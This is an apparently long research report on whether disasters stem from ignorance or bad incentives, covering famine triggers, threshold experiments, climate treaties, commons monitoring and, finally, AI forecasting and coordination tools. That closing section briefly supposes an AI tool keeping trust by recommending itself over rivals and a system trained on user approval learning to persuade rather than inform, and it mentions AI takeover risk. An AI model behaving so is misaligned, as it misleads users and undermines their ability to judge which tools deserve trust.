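Seal and Bailey suggested releasing famine money automatically when a warning passes a level donors agreed on in advance. Donors would decide before they know which crisis will come, and nobody would have to argue for spending while the politics are difficult.

Agreeing in advance also makes false alarms easier to defend. Suppose early aid costs 10 and saves 30 if a drought follows. When the chance of drought is 50 per cent, sending the aid saves 15 on average, which is more than it costs, but half the payments will prove unnecessary. An official who approves each payment personally may be blamed for those. She can defend herself more easily if she was following an agreement that said from the start that half would be false alarms.

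In 2014 aid agencies in Somalia agreed on a set of indicators meant to trigger an early response, but Clayton and her co-authors found that the agencies didn't keep them up to date or use them properly in the next drought. A smaller programme there had funding tied to its trigger. When the rains looked poor in June 2016, it began paying $30 a month to 803 of the poorest households in one region, according to Concern Worldwide's *How a rapid response helped to avert famine in Somalia this year*. In November, as the next rains appeared to be failing, Concern raised the payment to $50 and doubled the number of households. CALP, a network of agencies that give aid as cash, says the programme expanded greatly from February 2017, once donors released emergency funds. Because of the trigger, a small amount of money went out about eight months before the main response.

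The United Nations tried this on a larger scale in Bangladesh in July 2020. When forecasts of severe flooding passed an agreed level, it released $5.2 million within hours, and more than 23,000 households received about $53 each before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that these households were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that hadn't received the money. The study wasn't randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In a randomised trial in north-eastern Nigeria, households that were sent cash before floods took more precautions than those sent it afterwards.

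The insurance in the Indian trial was another kind of trigger, because it paid out if the monsoon came late. It protected farmers from a bad season but gave them no information about whether one was coming. Insured farmers invested more, by about as much as the forecast raised or lowered investment. But the increase came from those who expected an early monsoon, the same group that cut back when they received the forecast.

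A trigger can also miss a disaster for lack of knowledge, even when the incentives are in place. Bailey saw promise in African Risk Capacity, a scheme that would pay governments when rainfall measurements pointed to a drought. Malawi bought cover for the 2015–16 season and had a severe drought, but at first the scheme didn't pay. Its model was based on a slower-maturing maize than farmers actually grew, so it badly underestimated the number of people affected. After a review, the scheme paid about $8 million, many months late.

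A trigger can release only money that someone has already set aside, and Somalia is now short of such money. In June 2026 the WFP said that 2 million people there faced emergency-level hunger and that aid was reaching only 450,000 (Xinhua, 2026, *WFP Warns Funding Shortfall Fueling Somalia's Nutrition Crisis*). The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières says donors have made about $300 million available this year, compared with $2.2 billion in the drought of 2022 (Hanif, 2026, *Somalia malnutrition response hit by more than 80% funding drop*).

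Forecasters have since warned that heavy rains from October to December could bring floods as bad as those of 1997 and 2023. From October the WFP expects to help fewer than 5 per cent of the nearly 1.5 million people projected to face emergency hunger in Somalia, according to Xinhua's *WFP warns of critical funding shortfalls as climate risks surge in Somalia* (2026). That is fewer than 75,000 people, compared with over 4 million a month during the drought of 2022 and 2023.

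## Whether knowing the danger changes the incentives

The distant governor in the flood example had the same reason to do nothing, no matter what he learned about the river. But when many people have to act together, a new fact can change what each of them gains by doing their share. Ignorance and bad incentives are then hard to separate as causes of a disaster, because the ignorance may be making the incentives bad.

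Suppose ten players can each buy units of prevention at a cost of 1, and everyone knows that each player will lose 30 if the group buys fewer than 100 units in total. If the other nine buy 10 units each, the tenth player can save at most 10 by cutting back, and would lose 30. So he buys his 10, and so does everyone else. This is a coordination game, because he would buy nothing if he expected the others to buy nothing.

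Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 80 to 120, with every value equally likely. The group can make itself safe by buying 120 units, or 12 each, which is much better than losing 30 each. But one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by only 1/40. That is worth 7.5 to the group but only 0.75 to the player who buys the unit, less than the 1 it costs him, so he cuts back. The others reason the same way, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which they all end up buying nothing and losing 30.

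If the range is *w* units wide, a unit is worth 30/*w* to its buyer, so it is worth buying only if the range is narrower than 30 units. The economist Scott Barrett developed the theory behind this dividing line in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2012).

Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less. If the threshold is 100 and the loss could be anything from 20 to 40, a player who cuts back still saves at most 10 and loses 30 on average. Doubt about whether there is any danger can be more harmful, so a campaign to manufacture such doubt could still work. If the players thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the threshold didn't exist, they would expect to lose only 9 on average, less than the 10 they could save by cutting back.

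The players could avoid the loss either by learning where the threshold was or by caring about the whole group's losses, so both ignorance and incentives caused it.

### Experiments with poker chips

Barrett's theory predicts that learning about the threshold will make little difference until the range of possible thresholds is narrow enough, and then a large one. If ignorance were the whole problem, groups should instead do steadily better as they learn more about any part of the danger. They should do badly however much they learn if the problem were entirely one of incentives, because each player would rather leave prevention to others.

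Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, without mentioning the climate. The students played in groups of ten, and each received €11 to keep or spend on poker chips, plus €20 to cover any losses. A player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group, but everyone lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than a set threshold. When the threshold was 150, an equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and made nonbinding pledges of how much they would contribute.

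| Threshold | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, but uncertainty about the loss did not harm it. In each of the two failures in the top row, one person bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, a €1 chip lowered the chance of the loss by at most one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to its buyer. Each chip also paid the buyer 5 cents, so the buyer got back at most 20 cents, while the group as a whole got at most €2.

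Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others, about 166 chips on average, and then bought fewer than half that many. They still bought more than the theory predicts, since purely selfish players would have bought nothing. More than a third of them bought exactly ten chips, the number they could get cheaply.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the dividing line by comparing five thresholds with the same average. In this game, the dividing line is the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips.

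| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they may come from the same groups. The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss.

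Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty but saved no groups, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 saved four. Research on a real danger could likewise seem useless for years and then suddenly matter a great deal, although nobody can count on it reducing the uncertainty that far.

The last column also shows that people mostly kept their pledges when it was in their own interest. If countries are similar, some of the mistrust between them may result from the incentives they face.

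### Warnings that come halfway through

Those players made only one decision, whereas countries can adjust their policies every year and may learn more about a threshold as they approach it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tried to capture this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and gave $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total missed the threshold, everyone in it lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Ten groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it was between $0 and $240, but after five rounds twenty of those groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

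| What the group knew in the last five rounds | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 exactly | 90% | 90% |
| $108 to $132 | 70% | 61% |
| $84 to $156 | 40% | 38% |
| $0 to $240 | 30% | 42% |

The wide warning made no clear difference. Groups that received the narrow warning gave significantly more than groups without a warning. Their success rate was also higher, at 70 per cent compared with 30, but with only ten groups of each kind, that difference could have been chance. Uncertainty did less damage than in Magdeburg, perhaps because players could see what the others were giving and respond to it.

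Only two of the ten groups that received the narrow warning gave the $132, or $22 each, that would have made them safe. Hurlstone and colleagues see this as a failure of precaution, but selfish players would also give less than that. A player who has given $22 has $18 left, and a disaster would take $16.20 of it. Her last dollar lowers the chance of disaster by 1/24, so it is worth about 68 cents to her. The researchers' model predicts that self-interested groups will give about $125, and these groups gave $124 on average.

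A warning can also show that the threshold is nearer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) reports an online experiment on this, in which 750 people played a similar game in groups of five, with 40 tokens per person. All the groups that knew the threshold was 100 tokens, half of their money, reached it. Only 64 per cent of groups did when they knew it was 150, three-quarters of their money.

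A simplified calculation shows why the higher threshold is harder to reach even when everyone knows it. A player who gives nothing ends up with 4 tokens, because her group fails. If the threshold is 100 and she gives her share of 20, she ends up with 20 tokens if everyone else does the same and 2 if they don't. She should give her share if she thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the others will. If the threshold is 150, her share is 30 and she ends up with either 10 tokens or 1, so she should give only if she thinks that chance is more than one in three.

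Other groups started with a range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They gave more than groups that received no warning, but only 28 and 36 per cent of them, respectively, reached 150, compared with 28 per cent of groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the beginning. Part of the trouble was that only five rounds remained, in which the five players could add at most 100 tokens. A group that had given 50 in the first half could reach 150 only if everyone gave the maximum in every remaining round.

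### The ozone and climate treaties

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and nobody had identified a precise threshold that countries had to avoid. If countries behaved exactly like the students in Magdeburg, they would have struggled to protect the ozone layer under those conditions, so there must be other ways out of the prisoner's dilemma.

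The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the ozone and climate treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), emphasising what the United States expected to gain from each. American officials estimated that limits on CFCs would prevent many deaths from skin cancer at a modest cost, and that the benefits to the United States would far exceed the costs even if it acted alone. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. The estimates Sunstein used suggested that the treaty would cost the country more than it was worth, partly because it set no limits on emissions from developing countries and so would do little to slow warming.

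On Sunstein's account, the ozone problem was, for the United States, like the lake example with cheap treatment, because once the country knew about the harm, it could see that acting was in its own interest. Knowledge of chemistry also made substitutes possible. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986 and stood to make money from the replacements.

This kind of self-interest explains less about countries that expected to gain little. Barrett and Dannenberg say the treaty enforced cooperation by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. Suppose each country saves 8 by staying out but loses 0.1 in trade for every country that has joined. It does better outside while there are fewer than 80 members, but once there are more than 80 it wants to join, however little it knows about the ozone layer. The restrictions therefore turn a prisoner's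 dilemma into a coordination game.

Technical standards can have a similar effect. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, a treaty that limited oil pollution from tankers by setting standards that became more worthwhile for each country to adopt as others did so.

Countries agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. In 2009 they adopted a limit of 2°C and called it the scientific view, but Hurlstone and colleagues say scientists had not agreed on that threshold. Within a year, negotiators were discussing 1.5°C instead. By one estimate, the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets is between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the air already contains more than 350. Like the players who didn't know the threshold, countries have pledged less than their shared target requires.

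That similarity doesn't show that uncertainty about the threshold is what holds countries back. Cutting emissions means replacing much of the world's energy supply, which is far harder than replacing the gases in refrigerators and spray cans. The results for the 150-token threshold suggest that cooperation on something so expensive would be difficult even if everyone knew where the danger began. Fossil fuel companies also spread doubt about the science. With only two treaties to compare, we can't separate these causes.

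Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade measures against climate change too, though they accept it is a more complex problem. A ban on trade in CFCs affected a few products, while almost everything countries trade takes energy to make. Broad restrictions would therefore also hurt the countries imposing them, and other countries might doubt the threat. Cheaper solar panels and batteries reduce what a country gives up by cutting emissions, much as substitutes did for CFCs, and they don't depend on threats.

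### Small stakes and stubborn uncertainty

A student who might lose €15 is in a very different position from a government deciding on energy policy. The players in these experiments had equal resources and suffered any loss within the hour, whereas countries are unequal and their leaders may have left office before the damage comes. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with unequal players by Alessandro Tavoni and others. The software made three poor players give the maximum in the early rounds while three rich players gave nothing. Once everyone was free to choose, the rich still gave less. Letting the players make non-binding pledges greatly improved their chances of avoiding the loss, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference.

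Players in the main experiments also knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Governments seldom know the odds for a real threshold. *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) found that uncertainty about the threshold did the most harm when players didn't know the odds.

Scientists may not be able to narrow the range enough. Many methods for detecting a tipping point check whether a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances. *Time Irreversibility as an Indicator of Approaching Tipping Points in Earth Subsystems* (2026) warns that these methods are prone to false alarms, because changing background noise can look like a slower recovery. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) also discusses other explanations for such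 signals. A more precise warning may be possible only near the threshold, when there may be too little time to avoid crossing it.

A warning can increase cooperation even if it is imprecise. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which people cooperated more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none.

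## Monitoring and the management of shared resources

A herder may understand the danger of overgrazing, and know exactly how many cows a pasture can feed, but still not know whether his neighbour is secretly grazing an extra one.

If people ruin shared resources because they do not know the danger, they should hold back once they learn that the resource is running out. If they do it because of bad incentives, they should take too much even when they know, but stop when others can see and punish overuse. If the problem lies in how organisations work, the people who see the damage will often have no way to reach those who set the limits. And if incentives cause the ignorance, we should expect people who report on the resource to slant their reports when honesty would cost them money.

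### How some villages escape Hardin's trap

Hardin's pasture is a common-pool resource. Ostrom explains in *Reformulating the Commons* that one person's use of such a resource leaves less for the others, and that it is hard to keep anyone out. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described Swiss mountain pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals that their users had managed for centuries, mostly under rules they had made themselves. She also described communities that failed, so her claim was only that people can escape the trap.

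She found that the lasting arrangements had much in common, and summed this up in eight "design principles":

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits roughly match what they put in.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- Monitors watch the resource and the users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
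- Penalties are graduated, which means they start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes cheaply and quickly.
- The government lets them organise.
- Where the resource belongs to a larger system, such as a river that feeds many canals, local bodies form part of larger ones.

Ostrom drew her design principles from cases whose outcomes she already knew, which makes it easy to see a pattern that isn't there. But in 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás checked the principles against 91 other studies and found that the evidence mostly supported them.

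### What monitoring does

Good rules often make cheating easy to see. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 said that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who enforced it kept half of every fine. *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* (Janssen, Lee and Tyson) describes Alpine villages where people may cut trees only at an agreed time, so anyone cutting at another time is obviously breaking the rule. When farmers take turns using a canal, the next farmer is usually there waiting for the water and can see if the one before him takes too long.

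These arrangements also solve the problem of who will do the monitoring. Watching the neighbours is a public good, so selfish villagers would leave it to someone else unless it took almost no effort or rewarded them personally.

Once people know who has broken a rule, they can punish him, but many of the fines Ostrom found were too small to deter a purely selfish person. Suppose an extra cow earns its owner 10, the fine is 4, and the monitor catches half of the offenders. An offender then pays 2 on average, so cheating is still profitable. A small fine makes more sense if most people are willing to follow the rule provided that others do. It lets someone who slipped, or who had a bad year, know that people noticed, without making an enemy of him, and it shows everyone else that he didn't get away with it. If he keeps breaking the rule, the fines go up, and he may eventually lose his right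 to use the pasture.

Monitoring can keep people obeying a rule even when nobody is fined for breaking it. In a hypothetical village of 100 households, 10 always cheat and the other 90 obey the rule as long as they think at least 80 households are obeying it. The 90 will keep obeying if they can see how many others do, but a false rumour that only 70 obey would make them all stop. An accurate report would prevent this, but it could also end cooperation. If only 70 households really were obeying, publishing that figure would make them stop too.

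### Talk, fines and forests

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested the common assumption that people can't make credible promises unless an outsider enforces them. Eight students each had 25 tokens per round to invest. Each token paid 5 units in a safe investment or 23 − *X*/4 units in a shared one, where *X* was the total number of tokens the group had put in the shared investment.

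The group does best with 36 tokens in the shared investment. Each token then pays 14, 9 more than the safe return, for a total gain of 324. But selfish players would put in 8 tokens each, or 64 altogether. Each token would then pay only 7, and the total gain would be 128, about 40 per cent of the maximum. In some versions, players could talk between rounds or pay a fee to fine another player whose investments they could see.

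| What players could do | Share of the possible gain | After subtracting fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | n/a |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | n/a |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | n/a |
| Talk once, and agree to use fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion were nearly useless because players spent so much on punishing one another, sometimes apparently in revenge. Discussion helped a great deal, even though nobody could enforce the promises players made. Groups that chose their own system of fines did best, and they hardly needed to use it. But only a few groups made that choice, and they may have been unusually cooperative to begin with.

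Janssen and colleagues report that talking works less well when players have less information about the resource and one another. They suggest this is because many players are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to.

Thousands of herders in Ethiopia's Bale mountains depend on the forest for their living, according to *Conditional homo cooperativus* (2010). In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) used an experiment to count the conditional cooperators in 49 forest groups there. They compared the results with the state of each group's forest and how much effort people put into monitoring. Groups with more conditional cooperators had better forests, and monitoring was one of the main ways they got others to cooperate.

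Nobody assigned the herders to their groups at random, so something else could explain part of the link. For example, a healthy forest might make people more trusting. In later work, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, Rustagi tried to rule out such explanations. He found that forests did best where groups had both formal rules and cooperative values.

### Trials in six countries

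Communities that choose to monitor themselves may be better organised than others, so their success doesn't show what monitoring would do elsewhere. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues avoided this problem by introducing monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and comparing them with 347 others (*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, 2021). These details come from Purohit's research brief of the same title.

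| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Cutting by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

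The organisers trained local monitors and paid them for regular reports over a year or slightly more. The findings went to residents through leaflets, posters or meetings, and in most countries to whoever managed the resource. In five countries, at least 80 per cent of the communities did some monitoring in every quarter, but far fewer did in Brazil. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* links this partly to difficulty getting leaders and residents to coordinate.

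Across the six countries, monitoring reduced overuse or pollution and made people more satisfied with the resource, but Slough and colleagues call the effects modest. The effects were largest where the problem had been worst. Residents didn't consistently become more committed to conservation (commitment rose in Liberia and fell in Peru), so greater commitment probably doesn't explain the overall result. But residents did learn more about the resource and what was damaging it, and the trials can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of being watched.

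A year is also too short to show whether a forest will survive. 3ie's *Designing effective land management programmes for both people and the environment* (2025) reviewed 60 programmes that gave communities more control, granted land rights, or protected certain areas. People used land more sustainably in the short term, but the review found no statistically significant effect on longer-term environmental outcomes. In one Kenyan programme, land degradation got worse in some places after the programme ended.

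Evidence from public services suggests that monitoring works best when people who misbehave face consequences. Ezequiel Molina (2019) reviewed 15 studies, mostly of schools and clinics, and concluded that monitoring by citizens can reduce corruption. But *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* reports a health care trial, with more than 14,000 households, in which giving people information slightly improved treatment but didn't reduce child deaths. There was no sign that monitoring by citizens had caused the improvement. Patients who learn that their clinic is bad may have no way to penalise it, and the nearest alternative may be a day's walk away.

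### Who pays the monitor

The Törbel official kept half of the fines, which gave him a reason to catch people. In the Indian state of Gujarat, by contrast, the people checking factories for pollution had an incentive to overlook violations.

Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 of these plants. The average audit cost the plant about 24,000 rupees, while measuring the pollution properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. An honest auditor would have lost about 16,000 rupees on the job and probably would not have been hired again.

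Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and 73 per cent of their readings fell just below it. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 41 per cent of plants met the limit, and 19 per cent of the readings were just below it. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all already considered the audits unreliable before the engineers took their measurements.

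The researchers then changed the system for a randomly chosen half of the plants. They assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports that a plant met the standard fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to choosing more honest auditors. The plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest ones. These were at the greatest risk because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It had cut off water or electricity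 to about a tenth of the plants in the previous year.

The changes gave the regulator a better chance of finding out what the owners were doing, but nobody taught the owners anything new about the harm pollution does. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Some cheating continued, since 39 per cent of the new particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings.

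### The northern cod

Danger and conduct are harder to separate in the collapse of the cod off Newfoundland, in eastern Canada. Foreign trawlers had badly depleted the fish by the 1970s. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 miles from its coast, and government scientists expected the cod to recover. The plan was to catch about a fifth of them each year.

The scientists estimated the cod population partly from how much the trawlers caught per hour. That rate stayed high as the fish disappeared, because cod gather in dense shoals and crews were getting better at finding them. An overestimate lets boats take too large a share of the stock. If scientists think there are 1,000 fish and allow boats to catch 200, but there are really 500, the boats take two-fifths of them instead of a fifth. Inshore fishermen complained in the mid-1980s that their catches were shrinking, but officials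 gave the complaints little weight.

In 1989 the scientists realised that they had greatly overestimated the stock. Keeping to the original plan would have meant a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, less than half of the previous year's 266,000. The government, worried about jobs, set the quota at 235,000. In July 1992 it closed the fishery, and some 30,000 people eventually lost their work. The government allowed limited fishing in some later years but didn't formally end the closure until 2024.

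Researchers disagree about what mattered most. In a 1996 paper, the fisheries scientists Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire emphasised the overestimates. A year later, Jeffrey Hutchings, Walters and Richard Haedrich accused the government of interfering with its own scientists and hiding their uncertainty. Others give more weight to unusually cold water.

Whether ignorance or bad incentives better explains the loss of the cod depends on the date. An accurate count in the early 1980s might have saved them, because the government could have kept quotas down before more boats and fish plants came to depend on them. By 1989 the government had a much better estimate but cut the quota by only 12 per cent. A minister could honestly have doubted scientists who had just changed their minds so drastically, but he would have had less reason to gamble that they were wrong if voters' jobs had not depended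 on the quota.

Better monitoring of the boats would also have improved the science. Crews threw small cod overboard to save their quota for more valuable fish, and the discarded cod died without appearing in the catch records. Scientists were unaware of the danger partly because they did not know what the crews were doing.

### From villages to states

Even successful local arrangements can fail when outsiders arrive. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) describes Mexican fishers who set up their own marine reserves. Without support from higher levels of government, they couldn't keep other boats out for long. States are in a similar position, since there is no government above them to back up their agreements.

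Villagers can also try a rule, see how it works and change it the next season. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic may leave no chance to correct the rules that failed to prevent it. Graduated penalties suit these risks poorly too, because the small fine that makes sense for a villager's first extra cow is too weak for a first offence that could kill millions. Violations can also be harder to detect than extra cows, since a biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory.

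Monitoring does sometimes work between states. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing CFC-11, one of the main ozone-destroying gases, by 2010. In 2018 scientists measuring the air reported that emissions had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. But China had little to gain from protecting these producers, and the gas drifted across borders, where other countries could measure it. Other countries could not detect a secret stock of pathogens this way unless it escaped.

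How much it helps to monitor a rival depends on which game the two countries are playing. In a coordination game, seeing that the other side is holding back can be enough to make a country hold back too. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, pushing ahead is worth 1 more than holding back, whatever the other side does. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* and the penalty is *F*, holding back becomes the better choice when *d* × *F* is more than 1. With a penalty of 4, inspectors need to catch more than a quarter of cheats. If there is no penalty and the other side can't retaliate, pushing ahead is the better choice even when inspectors catch every cheat.

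Information about the danger can reduce what a country expects to gain by pushing ahead. Learning about nuclear winter, for example, lowers the expected gain from striking first. But if two countries already understand the danger and still stand to gain by pushing ahead, more research on how bad the disaster would be won't stop them. Inspections might stop them if the penalty for cheating is large enough.

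## What AI tools for reasoning and forecasting could and could not fix

Better information can get people out of some races, while others need an agreement with penalties for breaking it. Some researchers hope AI can help with both. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make the case in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They sort the useful tools into three groups. Epistemic tools help people anticipate dangers and reason about them, for example by making forecasts or checking facts. Coordination tools help people reach agreements and keep them. The remaining tools each deal with a particular danger, such as software that stops people from synthesising pandemic viruses.

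They treat understanding a danger and agreeing on what to do about it as separate steps, because a group can understand a problem while its members' own interests still keep them from solving it. In the lake example, the five owners could learn from a forecasting system that their solvent is poisonous, but if treating it is expensive, they would also need an agreement that all five will do so.

A negotiating tool might resolve some disputes that a forecast can't, such as Fearon's dispute over land, in which North has a secret weapon it dare not reveal. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a neutral AI mediator that hears both sides' secrets and proposes a deal without passing them on. The mediator could learn about the weapon and suggest that North take 80 of the 100, which is better for both sides than war. But South would have to trust the mediator,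 and North would sometimes still gain by misleading it. *Sketches* also says that nobody can yet make such a system secure enough for high stakes.

Companies could use coordination tools to fix prices, and a small group could use them to plan a coup. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to make credible threats, or commit humanity to choices before it is wise enough to make them.

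They don't expect to speed up any tool's arrival by decades, since companies will build whatever is profitable. But when AI is improving quickly, having a protective tool even a few months sooner could mean it arrives before the danger it protects against.

### The case for better beliefs

Lukas Finnveden makes a bolder claim for epistemic tools in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover and most of the risk of extinction come from "unforced errors". Few powerful people want either outcome, but he thinks many underestimate the risk of a takeover. If he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about that risk, he would more than halve his own estimate of it.

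That would be an enormous benefit, although the figure is only his judgement. The argument also has a gap, because people can cause a disaster that none of them wants without making a mistake, as Hardin's herdsmen do when they ruin their pasture.

Finnveden accepts that political and self-serving forces distort people's beliefs and won't go away by themselves. Among other things, he hopes that people will adopt a method more readily before they know what results it will give. A minister who is sure that her policy is safe may agree to let a trusted system assess it, and then find the result hard to reject. Donors rely on the same idea when they agree in advance to release famine money if a warning reaches a set level.

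He also says that people often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear enough. But in the experiments on strategic ignorance, nearly half of the participants avoided free information.

### Who would build the tools, and who would trust them

Forethought's later *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that AI systems will do more and more of the work of developing these tools. Anyone with enough computing power could then build a strong tool quickly, and the hard part would be getting people to trust the right ones. A mediocre tool that wins trust early could keep it by recommending itself over its rivals. Whoever has the best tool could also use it to gain money or political power and stay ahead.

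Forecasting tools are easier to check than reasoning tools. A forecast eventually proves right or wrong, but an argument that seems to clarify a difficult question may only be satisfying to read. If developers train a system on what users find helpful, it may learn to persuade users instead of informing them.

Forethought would like the builders of these tools to be well funded and impartial, but admits that such organisations may be hard to find. As a compromise, it suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives publish evaluations of other people's tools. The pollution audits in Gujarat support this idea, because an AI company that sells advice on whether AI is safe has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the factory it inspects.

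### How accurate AI forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model had 0.101. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The gap is roughly the difference between giving 72 per cent and 68 per cent to the outcome that happens. By extending the trend, the institute estimated that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a good deal since, so the best are probably now close to superforecasters on questions of this kind.

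Most catastrophes call for longer-range forecasts, which are harder to train AI systems to make. Finnveden notes that these systems can practise on an almost unlimited supply of questions about tomorrow's news, and can learn which kinds of reasoning work for forecasts a few months ahead. For forecasts more than a year ahead, he expects developers to have no outcomes to train on and to rely on human feedback. Developers could instead train a model only on old text and ask it about events that have since happened, but it is surprisingly hard to keep later information out, partly because websites update old articles.

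Rare events make it even harder to check a forecaster's record. Suppose one system puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is 82 per cent if the first system is right and 98 per cent if the second is, so after 20 such years we would still have little idea which to believe.

### Supplying a missing fact

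Farmers in Telangana changed their planting when they received a forecast that surprised them, and better hurricane forecasts reduced damage. An accurate and cheap AI forecaster could help many more people who would act on a better forecast.

AI tools could also help when someone else already has a fact that the decision-maker lacks. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt imagine a system that checks each new piece of information against everything an organisation knows and flags plans that may need rethinking. Such a system might have passed United's warning about the approach to Washington to the TWA crew, if the two airlines had been willing to share their records.

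Dangers that nobody has thought of are harder for AI tools to catch. An AI system that had learned its physics from the same scientists who made the Castle Bravo calculation might have ruled out the lithium-7 reaction every time it checked their work. Extra checks help much less when they share a weakness, as with the safeguards Scott Sagan studied.

More facts would have done little at Pirbright, or in Somalia in 2011, because the people with the money already knew of the danger.

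### Changing what rivals expect of each other

A forecast that everyone trusts can do more than a private one, because it can also change what each side expects the other to do. In the coordination game from the start of this report, a country holds back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too. Suppose each country has privately concluded that the technology is dangerous, but thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that the other has concluded the same. Both push ahead. If a public forecast raises that figure to 70 per cent, both hold back, even though neither has learned anything new about the technology.

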